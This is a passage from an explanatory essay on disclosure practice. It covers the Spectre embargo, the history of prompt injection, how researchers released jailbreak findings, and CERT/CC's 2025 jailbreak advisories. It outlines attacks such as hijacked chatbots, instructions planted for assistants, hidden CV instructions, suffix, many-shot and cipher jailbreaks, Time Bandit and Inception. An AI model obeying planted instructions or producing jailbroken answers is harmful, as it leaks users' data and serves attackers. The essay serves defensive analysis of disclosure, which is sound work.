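In late January the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers about the flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security had learned of them from the news. Critics worried that the Chinese state might have found out first and used the flaws against American computers. No evidence of this emerged, and Alibaba rejected the suggestion as baseless.

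The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already written to seven companies on 24 January to ask who had imposed the embargo and whether anyone had considered its effect on those left out of it. The members accepted that early publication can help attackers, but doubted that the companies had done a good job of handling a secret shared among so many parties. At a Senate hearing in July, to which Intel did not send a witness, senators objected that manufacturers had known about the flaws for months while the government kept using vulnerable processors.

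An Intel spokesman said in January that the company had meant to brief the government but that the early leak had prevented it. In February, Intel told the House committee that it had limited the information to companies that could help protect users, and that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Google said it had let the processor makers decide whom else to tell. Arm's witness at the Senate hearing said the company had concentrated on assessing the problem and reaching affected customers.

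Intel's argument has some merit, since every extra recipient makes a leak more likely and a government department can't repair a processor. But it doesn't explain why Intel left out CERT/CC, whose job is to prepare advice for the public, or the developers of operating systems that needed their own changes. The Chinese companies needed advance warning for the same reason Amazon did. A vendor that tells only its big customers also helps them compete with the small ones, even if it doesn't intend to.

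### New variants

Spectre is a class of flaws because the weakness comes from guessing, a technique that processors use everywhere. They have many mechanisms for it, and each can leave traces in several places. Project Zero and Microsoft announced another variant in May 2018, and researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a related family of Intel flaws, that August. In 2022 a team at ETH Zurich published Retbleed, which defeated a defence that many systems had adopted against the original Spectre. ETH Zurich announced another attack on Intel processors in May 2025.

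Manufacturers could eliminate the whole class of flaws by disabling speculative execution, but computers would become far too slow. They have instead restricted particular kinds of speculation, and each restriction slows the processor. The Zurich team measured a slowdown of between 14% and 39% from the Retbleed protections, depending on the processor. Some owners of machines that run only trusted programs reasonably turn such protections off.

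### When the secrecy was worth it

In both cases the embargo worked best while outsiders had no reason to look for a flaw. The DNS flaw stayed secret for fourteen weeks, despite a mailing to about 150 vendors, but for only 13 more days once its existence was public. The hurried Linux repairs revealed Meltdown in much the same way. Faber judged that the long private phase in 2008 had added only minimal risk, but he did so knowing that nobody had leaked the flaw or used it in an attack before the patches came out.

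Most of the benefit came from what vendors did during the embargo. CERT/CC could list the makers of DNS software, or find them by asking, and those makers could write a mitigation that protected their users without fixing the design flaw. They also had a deadline, so slow companies had a reason to finish and everyone else knew how long they were expected to keep quiet. The Spectre embargo also had a mitigation in preparation and a deadline, though the deadline moved. But too few parties were told, and many of those left out had work to do.

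An embargo would have been much harder to justify if no mitigation had been in preparation. Vendors would have used the time to look for one, which might be worthwhile for a few weeks, but there would have been no set date by which users would be safer. Processor makers have largely avoided that problem since 2018 by keeping only new variants secret. Spectre is public as a class, but researchers who find a new variant still report it privately, because manufacturers can usually mitigate it before a set date.

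## Prompt injection: reported privately, named publicly, still unfixed

Prompt injection was also first reported privately, by a small security company that told OpenAI about it in May 2022. This time, no engineers met to agree on a remedy and nobody set a date. Four months later someone else demonstrated the same weakness on Twitter, and it had a name within a day or so. Companies have since repaired many affected products, but nobody has removed the weakness itself.

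### One email to OpenAI

GPT-3 was OpenAI's main language model in 2022, and developers paid to build their own software on it. A developer offering translations, for example, wrote an instruction to translate, added the customer's text underneath, and sent both to the model as a single block of text. Staff at Preamble, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, found that instructions in the customer's text could override the developer's, and called this "command injection".

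According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI at 4:11 pm on 3 May, the day it discovered the attack, and OpenAI confirmed receipt half an hour later. Preamble sent more examples the next day, and the next entry in its timeline is from September. The attack still worked then, four months after the first report. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly what it did with the report, so it is unclear whether its engineers tried to fix the weakness and failed or never tried.

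Preamble's chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, wrote in *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that the company kept its methods secret because the attack was "so simple and devastatingly effective". The company also wrote a white paper and applied for patents on mitigations. But McHugh says in the same article that the flaw posed no critical threat to customers in 2022. Models had no access to company databases or the internet, so an attacker could get little more than prohibited text or a wrong classification. Preamble sells protection against prompt injection and benefits from having found it first, but other specialists have accepted its claim. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), a guide from the security firm NCC Group, credits the first report to Preamble's Jon Cefalu.

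Preamble mentions no deadline. The report would have become public on 17 June under CERT/CC's 45-day policy, and on 1 August under Project Zero's 90-day policy.

### Rediscovery on Twitter

Riley Goodside, who was posting experiments with GPT-3, demonstrated the weakness on Twitter on 11 or 12 September. (The tweet is dated the 12th, but the programmer Simon Willison, writing that day, says "yesterday".) Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that it threatened anyone whose software added a stranger's text to its own instructions, and compared it to SQL injection.

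Three days later, Twitter users took over a bot that a recruitment start-up had built on GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reported that they made it repeat embarrassing phrases. In one reply Willison reproduced, the bot promised to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. By Willison's account, the start-up had released the bot that same day, so it either had not seen his warning or was not worried by it.

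Cefalu then made Preamble's report public. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), he said he did so because of that month's news coverage and the attack's use in the wild. He posted the comment late on 23 September, although Preamble gives the release date as the 22nd. Preamble also released a preprint about the same weakness that month.

The embargo ended because others rediscovered the flaw, which can happen to nearly any embargo. The four months of secrecy probably did little harm, since few products gave a model powers that an attacker would want, but they don't seem to have achieved much either. In 2008, the makers of DNS software used a similar period to write patches, which administrators could install on the day the flaw was announced. In September 2022, developers who used GPT-3 got a name for the problem and a warning from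 a blogger, but no fix.

### The wrong kind of hope

Willison's comparison with SQL injection suggested a remedy. He hoped OpenAI would let developers send instructions and text separately, as programmers do with database commands and data. A reader soon pointed out that one OpenAI model already took the two in separate fields. It was vulnerable too, because the two were combined before the system interpreted them.

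Preamble had proposed a similar design, which labelled each token, the word fragment that a language model reads, as trusted or untrusted. Cefalu tried to popularise the phrase "Harvard Architecture Language Model", after a type of computer that keeps instructions and data in separate memories. Others also saw prompt injection as an old problem with a known kind of answer. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) described it as essentially SQL injection.

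Willison quickly lost confidence in a fix. On 16 September, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that separate channels looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with current language model architecture.

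### Instructions left for someone else's assistant

The people who hijacked the recruitment bot wrote to it directly. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described attackers planting instructions for someone else's assistant to read, and called this indirect prompt injection. Companies were connecting chatbots to search engines and email at the time, which gave attackers more places to plant instructions and more they could do with a hijacked assistant.

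The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI and Microsoft. They were unsure whether it counted as a new vulnerability and called the question "a grey area", because everyone in the field already knew that prompts could steer a model. They contributed a way to deliver the prompts and an account of what an attacker could then do.

They published because a fix might never come. A decade of research on fooling machine-learning systems suggested to them that a clear-cut defence would be difficult at the least, and companies were quickly adding language models to products. They wanted other researchers to start working on the problem and users to know the risk.

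The researchers took some care to limit harm. They planted no instructions where other people's assistants might find them, and tested on mock applications and on pages stored on their own computers. But they also released their code and prompts, which were then available to attackers as well as to developers who wanted to test their products.

### A name, a ranking and a catalogue entry

Publication gave people who had been working separately a common term. Preamble dropped "command injection" and now uses Willison's term, "prompt injection". In 2023 OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking web security risks, published a top ten for LLM applications with prompt injection first, as LLM01. Security teams that had never heard of Goodside or Greshake could find the problem at the top of a list they already consulted. Prompt injection was still first in December 2025, when the UK's National Cyber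 Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors.

The CWE catalogue of weaknesses now also has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces its definition and the CVE records filed under it. One record, from February 2025, concerns GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. It lists the affected versions and the remedy, which is to upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later. The technical report behind it is not public. An ordinary advisory worked here because GitLab could change its own product without fixing the model.

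A record for the code editor Windsurf is less useful. It lists version 1.10.7 as affected and describes the flaw in two sentences, but lists no fixed version, so users of 1.10.7 learn that they are affected but not what to do about it.

The wording of CWE-1427 is also open to question. "Improper neutralization", the catalogue's usual phrase for injection flaws, implies that a proper way to neutralise the input exists. The definition attributes the flaw to "the way these prompts are constructed", which is the deployer's work. Deployers can construct prompts badly, but even when a prompt is well constructed, the model may follow a third party's instructions.

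### Why the NCSC changed its comparison

The NCSC once found it helpful to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In 2023 it said prompt injection might prove to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a fix.

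David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. A database carries out commands but only stores or searches data, so programmers can enforce a boundary between the two. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training or markers can add a distinction between commands and data, but the underlying process does not make one.

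David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can normally fix this by making the program check who is asking. A language model can't check reliably, so David C wants organisations to assume it will sometimes be fooled and to limit the damage. If they can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests an LLM may be unsuitable for the task.

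"May never" is a judgement about current models, not a proof. Experts also thought SYN flooding couldn't be solved, until Bernstein found an answer within days of the attack on Panix. But he could build on a reliable mechanism, a number that TCP already put in every reply. Researchers have worked openly on prompt injection since 2022 without finding a comparable mechanism.

OpenAI's statements are compatible with the NCSC's view. In October 2025 it released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an assistant that acts on web pages. At the launch, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described systems for quickly identifying and blocking attack campaigns as the company learned of them. A company needs such systems if it expects some attacks to succeed. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, thought OpenAI was keenly aware of the problem and investing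 seriously in protections, but he remained sceptical of browser agents in general. In March 2026 OpenAI compared prompt injection to social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on employees, according to Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*. Employers train staff to recognise such tricks, but sensible employers also limit the damage that a deceived employee can do.

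### What the defences do

Some defences make the model less likely to obey planted instructions. Microsoft, for example, found that marking outside material as data makes injection harder. David C thinks such measures are worth having, except for lists of forbidden phrases. He also warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it stops prompt injection altogether.

The security researcher Michael Bargury is harsher. Annotating Stuckey's statement in an mbgsec post of the same title (2025), he called training a model not to follow instructions "mostly wasted effort" and said that OpenAI's earlier work on ranking instructions had made no difference to attackers. He and David C may be describing different aspects of the same defence, since training can make most attempts fail and still leave a patient attacker with one that works.

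Defenders can at least look for repeated attempts. David C advises deployers to log the model's inputs and outputs and to watch for failed attempts to use its tools, because an attacker will probably have to refine his attack. This helps less if the attacker can practise on his own account with the same product, because the victim's security team won't see those attempts.

The more dependable defences limit what the model can do after an injection succeeds. David C describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on designing systems this way. He credits a later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues with setting out designs for different situations. He also likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's.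 An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its owner would give the stranger. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so clever wording can't override it.

Such rules are harder to get right than they look. The Rule of Two, for example, allows an agent any two of three things: untrustworthy input, access to private data or systems, and the power to change things. Willison considered it a solid way to think about design, but then noticed that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change things could still do harm without seeing anything private. It might delete files on a stranger's instructions.

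Limiting privileges also doesn't protect the task the model was given. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in hers to approve it. The attack can succeed even if the model can only score CVs, because the score is all the candidate wants. The recruiter could have a person check the results, but that would take up some of the time the model was meant to save.

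### Whether each injection deserves a report

When a class of vulnerability has no fix, researchers must decide what to do each time they get another assistant to misbehave. Vendors generally ask them to report it privately. Bargury objected in April 2025 in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (mbgsec). He argued that when a vendor blocks the reported text, someone finds other text that works, often on the same day. The vendor can still call the problem fixed, so its customers relax even though they are as exposed as before.

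Bargury sees a successful injection as a demonstration of a choice the vendor has made. An attacker who takes control of an assistant can do anything it can do for its user, so making the assistant more powerful also makes it riskier. Customers need to see vivid examples of how this goes wrong to judge whether they want that tradeoff, and private reporting hides those examples. Bargury would reserve vulnerability disclosure for an agent's architecture, where a vendor may have taken a risk without realising it.

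He wants researchers to share individual injections openly, as they share malware. When researchers find a new virus, they publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that everyone's security software can look for it. They don't privately report each new virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

The opposing case comes mostly from what companies and researchers do. Someone whose private data is leaking through one product gains a lot when the vendor closes that leak, even if the model remains vulnerable to prompt injection. In December 2023 OpenAI began restricting the image links through which a hijacked ChatGPT could send out data. Willison welcomed the measures, though he found them a bit odd. In April 2025 the security company Tenable reported that a crafted link could start a ChatGPT conversation containing an attacker's instructions. OpenAI responded with protections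 against automatic submission and changes to its link checks, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*. An attacker can't get past these repairs just by choosing different words and has to find another route.

Even quickly blocking particular prompts has some value. Bargury dismissed it as "a PR strategy", but Willison thought it should at least shorten the time a new attack works. For a product with millions of users, shortening that time by a few days could protect many people.

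Private reports can also fail to reach the vendor. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API logs unpatched data exfiltration* describes a flaw in the page where developers read logs of their applications' conversations. The flaw could leak data even if developers had used every available defence. PromptArmor reported it through Bugcrowd, a company that screens reports for OpenAI, and followed up four times, but Bugcrowd closed the report as "Not applicable". OpenAI had not seen the report, and it confirmed the flaw and began work on a fix only after PromptArmor published. Bargury could cite this as a failure of private reporting, but it is also a strong example of an instance worth reporting, because OpenAI could repair the log page.

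Most of these repairs changed the software around the model, so Bargury's exception for architecture would cover them. The two sides differ only over reports in which the wording is new but the product's weakness is already known. He is probably right that reporting those privately achieves little, but his comparison with malware is flawed. A hash lets defenders recognise a virus without giving anyone a copy, but the hash of a prompt is useless as soon as an attacker changes a comma, and publishing the prompt itself would reveal the attack.

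## How researchers have released jailbreak findings: full, redacted or withheld

Publishing a working jailbreak prompt gives the attack to every reader, so researchers have to decide what to include in their papers. They can publish or withhold the explanation of the method, the software that generates attacks, the prompts that worked and the model's harmful answers. Many publish some of these and withhold others. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that some researchers release code openly, some observe an embargo and some include a disclosure statement. It suggests that the field would benefit from a more uniform norm.

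### The suffix attack of 2023

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, showed that software could generate any number of character strings that, when added to a request, made several companies' chatbots answer requests they would otherwise refuse. The paper came out on a Thursday, and the New York Times reported that day that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week" (Metz, 2023). The companies therefore had a few days' notice at most, compared with the 90 days that Project Zero allows.

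With a few days' notice, each company blocked the attacks described in the paper, according to WIRED, but none had worked out how to block such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT. Three months' notice might have led to better filters but probably not a fix, because experts had worked on similar attacks against image recognition for nearly a decade without solving the problem.

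Zou and colleagues wrote that they were disclosing the research "in full". According to their slides with Wang, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, they released the paper, the code and some example prompts. But Metz reported that they held back other strings to prevent widespread misuse. Withholding them can't have achieved much, because anyone with the code could generate more. The researchers also made the code easier to use, adding a demonstration about three weeks after publication and a faster version a year later, according to project notes copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

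They defended the release partly by arguing that jailbreaks did little damage at the time. "Having a chatbot say mean things to you isn't that harmful at this point", they wrote in the slides. They expected the danger to grow once companies let models act on their own, and wanted people to know about the weakness before then.

### Anthropic's many-shot post

*Many-shot jailbreaking*, a post Anthropic published on 2 April 2024, described a jailbreak that worked on the company's own models. The technique exploits the very long prompts that newer models accept. Anthropic had already briefed academic researchers and competing developers in confidence. It did not name them or say how much notice they had, so it is hard to tell whether its competitors were as well prepared as Anthropic.

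Anthropic had mitigations on its own systems before it published, and it could also tell other developers which defences had worked and which had not. Limiting the length of prompts would stop the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefit of long inputs. Training the model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack only meant that the attack needed a longer prompt to succeed. Classifying and altering the prompt before the model read it worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

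Anthropic's reasons for publishing resembled those of Zou and colleagues. It expected others to discover the attack soon and did not think current models posed truly catastrophic risks, though it said future ones might. By that reasoning, the case for publishing a jailbreak weakens as models become more capable.

### Three disclosure statements from 2026

In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) of the security company Adversa AI presented a jailbreak that uses a pattern of examples to override a model's refusals. They gave OpenAI the full technical details, results and prompt templates before publication, but don't say when, or whether OpenAI replied. In the published paper, they redacted the harmful text in their examples and shortened the model's answers, but deliberately left the structure of the attack visible. They offered the complete answers on request for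 "legitimate research purposes".

Some researchers have argued that hiding the method would bring little security, because anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. Secrecy is worth more, though, if the attack is hard to think of. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) instead treats ease of use as a reason to withhold material. It describes a plan to release the code and trained models without restriction but not a collection of finished attack prompts, since "using them requires no technical skill or compute".

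Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, used an automated attacker in *ADVERSA* to pursue harmful requests over several turns of conversation with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He notified nobody, because the approaches that succeeded were already well documented and he saw no new vulnerability to report. He withheld the exact prompts and the descriptions of two of his five test objectives because he thought precise wording could help attackers without benefiting research much. Other researchers can ask him for the withheld material.

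The researcher's argument for not reporting the attack to developers is a reasonable case against an embargo, since a class of attack that is already published can't be kept secret. But the developers could still have used his exact prompts to test their filters, and they would have to notice the paper and write to him to get those prompts.

Rivasseau, of McGill University, gives a much fuller record of his reports in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026). He found that several companies' models would answer harmful requests written in cipher, which safety filters treat as gibberish. He wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and received no meaningful feedback. He then emailed individual Anthropic researchers at addresses he found on their papers. One replied and promised to pass his detailed report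 to the relevant teams.

OpenAI was easier to reach. Rivasseau filled in its content-report form on 20 May and had replies within days. He supplied a full transcript, and the support staff thanked him and passed his findings on. Also on 20 May, he sent Google two reports through Gemini's built-in reporting tool, but got no reply to either.

Rivasseau wrote that "we are not releasing our findings for now", to give the companies time. But the paper containing that sentence was public by 9 September, along with the method, results and sample answers. The sentence may be left over from a confidential conference submission. By then OpenAI and Google had had 112 days and Anthropic more than four months, longer than Project Zero would have allowed. Rivasseau still withheld his code, which he said would be safe to publish once mitigations had made it useless.

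By 5 June, Google's model was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model that doesn't let developers switch off the reasoning it does before answering. Rivasseau had told his contact at Anthropic that compulsory reasoning was the easiest defence, and he "would like to believe" that his report played a role. He acknowledges that the trend had already begun, and he has no direct evidence that either company acted because of him.

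| Case | Who was told first | Notice | Published | Held back | Mitigation that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | A few days at most | Method, code, some strings | Other strings | Companies blocked the published attacks |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Other developers and academics, not named | Not stated | Method, results of several defences | Not stated | Anthropic protected its own systems before publishing |
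| Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026 | OpenAI | Not stated | Method, redacted templates | Harmful text; full answers available on request | None reported |
| Owiredu-Ashley, 2026 | Nobody | None | Results; software, logs and attacker model, by his account | Exact prompts and two objectives, available on request | None reported |
| Rivasseau, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Over four months for Anthropic, 112 days for the others | Method, results, sample answers | Code | Changes at Google and Anthropic, with no proven link to his reports |

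### Would attackers find the method anyway?

Most of these researchers argue that publication gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Sometimes their reason is that the method is already public, which a reader can check. Owiredu-Ashley, for example, cites earlier papers that describe the same approaches. *Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces the text of a jailbreak because the text already circulated freely and the paper couldn't make its argument without it.

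Researchers sometimes argue that attackers would soon discover the method themselves, but they mostly assert this forecast. Zou and colleagues thought "any dedicated team" would find their attack, and Anthropic thought independent discovery of many-shot jailbreaking was likely. Both could point to similar earlier work, but neither had an estimate of how long discovery would take.

Later cases give the forecast some support. Polyakov and Kuznetsov acknowledge that Guo, Li and Kankanhalli developed a closely related attack at around the same time. Rivasseau believed his attack was new, but *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) had already discussed defences against what seem to be related techniques and called them straightforward to implement. But researchers read the same papers and look for jailbreaks full time, so the overlap in their findings is only weak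 evidence of how quickly a criminal would find the same attacks.

Even a correct forecast that attackers will find a method in six months wouldn't justify publishing it at once, because the developer can use those six months to work on a fix. Publication can also make the method available to anyone who can install a program, not just a dedicated team. A few specialists knew about SYN flooding by 1994, but the wave of attacks came only after magazines printed working code in 1996.

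The argument that a paper adds little to what is already public gets easier to make each time somebody publishes. In 2023 Zou and colleagues pointed to the jailbreaks that people had already written by hand. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (2024) released its findings in full, after notice to OpenAI and Anthropic, because others had published comparable techniques under similar conditions. *REPRO* (2026), which describes a program that generates and refines attacks, could point to simpler automated methods that were already widely available. Each group may have been right that its own paper added little, but the papers together could still have made jailbreaking a good deal easier.

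### What redaction can slow

Nobody seems to have measured how long a reader needs to rebuild a jailbreak from a redacted paper. Redaction could plausibly slow misuse, but that depends on what the researchers cut.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov redacted harmful text. The researchers behind *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that also covers image generators, notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI. The paper redacts sensitive pictures or describes them in words, and reserves the full dataset for vetted researchers who sign a data use agreement. Redactions like these keep a paper from supplying weapon instructions or abusive images, but they do much less to hide the jailbreak, which a reader can use to get new answers from the model.

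Removing the prompts makes more work for attackers, unless the researchers also release something that writes prompts. Owiredu-Ashley withheld his prompts but says he is releasing the model he trained to produce them. The REPRO researchers withheld their full collection of attacks but released code that lets users "generate their own attack corpora". They don't appear to have notified any vendor, since their methods and test questions were already public. They intend to do so if they later find unreported kinds of attack.

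A redaction may also come too late. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) is about a different weakness, in which language models recommend software packages that don't exist and an attacker could register the invented names to distribute malware. The researcher removed from the latest version all the names that an outsider could register, but earlier versions had printed a top-ten table, and he acknowledges that those names are already public.

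Researchers may treat withholding their materials as enough. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Counting general defensive advice, 11 of the 27 papers that released their code or prompts offered some countermeasure, compared with 7 of the 27 that withheld them. The four-paper difference could be due to chance, but the researchers who withheld materials did not make up for it by offering countermeasures more often.

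### Do defenders need working examples?

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) came with a public database of attack features and prompt templates, which the researchers believed was "essential" for defenders to understand how attacks get past current filters. The evidence from the other cases is mixed on this point. The researchers also sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026.

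Working examples help a company block those same examples, as the response to Zou and colleagues shows, but they are less useful against variants. Anthropic's training against many-shot prompts only postponed the attack. Rivasseau points out that there are far too many possible ciphers for a filter to learn harmful requests in each one. He proposes compulsory reasoning and a filter that recognises attempts to communicate covertly. A developer needs to understand how the attack works to design these defences, and a large stock of prompts would add fairly little.

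Developers who want examples can get them privately, as OpenAI did from Polyakov and Kuznetsov, so the need to train filters justifies sending prompts to developers but is a poor reason to publish them. Private reports leave out other defenders, however, including deployers, companies that sell filters and people who run openly available models. Release on request is meant partly for them, but Polyakov and Kuznetsov don't explain how they will judge whether a purpose is legitimate, and Owiredu-Ashley doesn't say how he will verify that someone is a safety researcher. Anyone who needs the material quickly also depends on the researchers still responding to requests.

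*Voluntary Servitude* (2026), a study of an attack on AI agents, prints a defence in full but only one example from each family of attacks. The researchers notified the providers of every model they tested, the vendors of four agents that browse the web and two makers of detection tools, and sent each of them the defence with the report. Each notice began a 90-day embargo, which the researchers extend if a fix is under way. The complete attack templates will be available only after the embargo and on request. Deployers can try the published defence immediately, but attackers can read it too, so its value will depend on how well it works against people who know exactly what it is.

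## CERT/CC's 2025 advisories on jailbreaks

Rivasseau spent weeks trying to find someone at each company who would act on his report. A coordinator can take over that work, and in 2025 CERT/CC did so for three jailbreaks, in two notes. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789) came out in January and covers one product. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211) followed in April and covers eight services. CERT/CC used its ordinary form for both notes, but the form suited the single-product note better.

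### Time Bandit

Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak, called Time Bandit, that bypassed ChatGPT-4o's safeguards by confusing the model about the historical period in which a conversation was set. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its advisory 45 days later, on 30 January 2025, as its policy prescribes.

CERT/CC also tested the jailbreak itself. ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt with a notice that it violated the usage policies, but still answered it, and CERT/CC got the same result several times in a row. Apparently a filter flagged the request but didn't stop the model from replying. The test gave readers independent confirmation and OpenAI a specific problem to fix. But CERT/CC also mentioned which choice of historical period worked more often, which helps almost no one except people attempting the jailbreak.

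Under "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability, and quoted a spokesperson who had only expressed appreciation for the report and said that the company was constantly working to make its models safer. The vendor table, however, lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and notes that CERT/CC has received no statement. Perhaps the quotation reached CERT/CC through a channel that isn't used to fill in the table. The record includes no date for the mitigation and no sign of a second test. When CERT/CC reissued it in July 2026, it still stated both that ChatGPT-4o contained the vulnerability and that OpenAI had mitigated it, with no indication of when anyone had last checked.

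### Two jailbreaks on eight services

Kuszmar also reported one of the two jailbreaks in the April note. It is called Inception and relies on fictional scenarios. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which begins by asking the model how it should not reply. Each worked on several companies' models with almost identical wording, and CERT/CC took this as evidence of "a systemic weakness".

It notified the companies over about a month and published on 25 April.

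| Company | Notified | Notice | Status in the text | Status in the vendor table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | Affected by both | Unknown; no statement |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | Affected by both | Not affected by Inception, unknown for the other; statement dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | Affected by Inception | Unknown; no statement |
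| X | 8 April | 17 days | Affected by both | Unknown; no statement |
| Microsoft | No date given | Not known | Copilot affected by both | No entry |

If CERT/CC had counted 45 days separately for each company, the deadline would have been 20 April for the companies it told first and 23 May for X. It had to pick one date, and it is reasonable not to let the company told last delay the rest. The short notice probably did X little harm, since a company can block particular wordings within days and nobody could have produced a real fix even in 45 days.

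Microsoft's absence from the table is harder to explain. CERT/CC may have thought that telling OpenAI, whose models Copilot uses, was enough, or it may have left out a row.

### "Low severity", but everywhere

CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but added that their systemic nature raised the risk. It gave no severity score and did not explain why it considered the severity low, although it listed instructions concerning weapons and malware among the things an attacker might obtain. The severity depends largely on whether the jailbroken models' answers are correct and go beyond what a search engine would find. CERT/CC did not report examining any answers or, unlike in January, testing the jailbreaks.

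A jailbreak that works on eight services is not obviously more dangerous than one that works on a single service, because an attacker who wants one forbidden answer needs only one service that will give it. The breadth matters more to defenders, because a fix at one company leaves the attacker seven others to try. CERT/CC also could not advise people to switch products, as it did with browsers in 2004, because most of the best-known chatbots were affected.

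### Who had changed what

In the one-sentence solution field, CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. According to the table, six of the seven companies had provided no statement. The seventh, DeepSeek, promised to keep improving its protections but didn't mention having changed anything. CERT/CC may well have received private assurances from some companies, but readers can't tell from the note which services had changed.

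"Prevent" is also a strong word. CERT's SYN flooding advisory opens with a warning that there was no complete solution. The April note has no such warning, though it needed one at least as much.

The text lists DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks, but the table lists it as "Not Affected" by Inception. DeepSeek's statement partly explains the discrepancy. The example it received apparently showed the model revealing its "internal parameters" and "system prompt", the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up and so had leaked no information. It therefore considered this "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the architecture.

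DeepSeek therefore accepted that the jailbreak worked but disputed what kind of flaw it was. A reader could easily miss this, because CERT/CC did not mention any leaked settings in its own description. DeepSeek could be right about the architecture without CERT/CC being wrong. Models from different companies may fail in the same way because the companies trained them on similar text and taught them to refuse by similar methods. That would be a systemic weakness even if the architecture did not cause it.

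The contradiction is worse in the machine-readable version of the note. CERT/CC also publishes its notes in CSAF, a standard format that security tools can read automatically. It supports only two statuses there, "known affected" and "known not affected", so every company marked "Unknown" is left out. The only company with a status for the two jailbreaks is DeepSeek, which is marked as not affected, so a tool that relied on the status fields would find no affected companies.

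### What a reader could do with it

Suppose a travel agency runs a customer-service chatbot on Mistral's model, and its security manager reads the note on the day it appears. She learns that two kinds of jailbreak work on Mistral's service, but not which versions of the model they work on, whether Mistral is among the companies that made changes, or whether anyone has tried the jailbreaks since. She has no harmless test to run on her own chatbot, and CERT/CC doesn't suggest any precautions, such as screening the chatbot's answers or watching for customers who keep steering it towards weapons. Ordinary ChatGPT users get no advice either, but jailbreaks aren't aimed at them.

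The description of the method is short, but it probably gave attackers with experience of jailbreaks at least a starting point. The security manager learned that she had reason to worry, but a better set of fields would have helped her without revealing more about the method.

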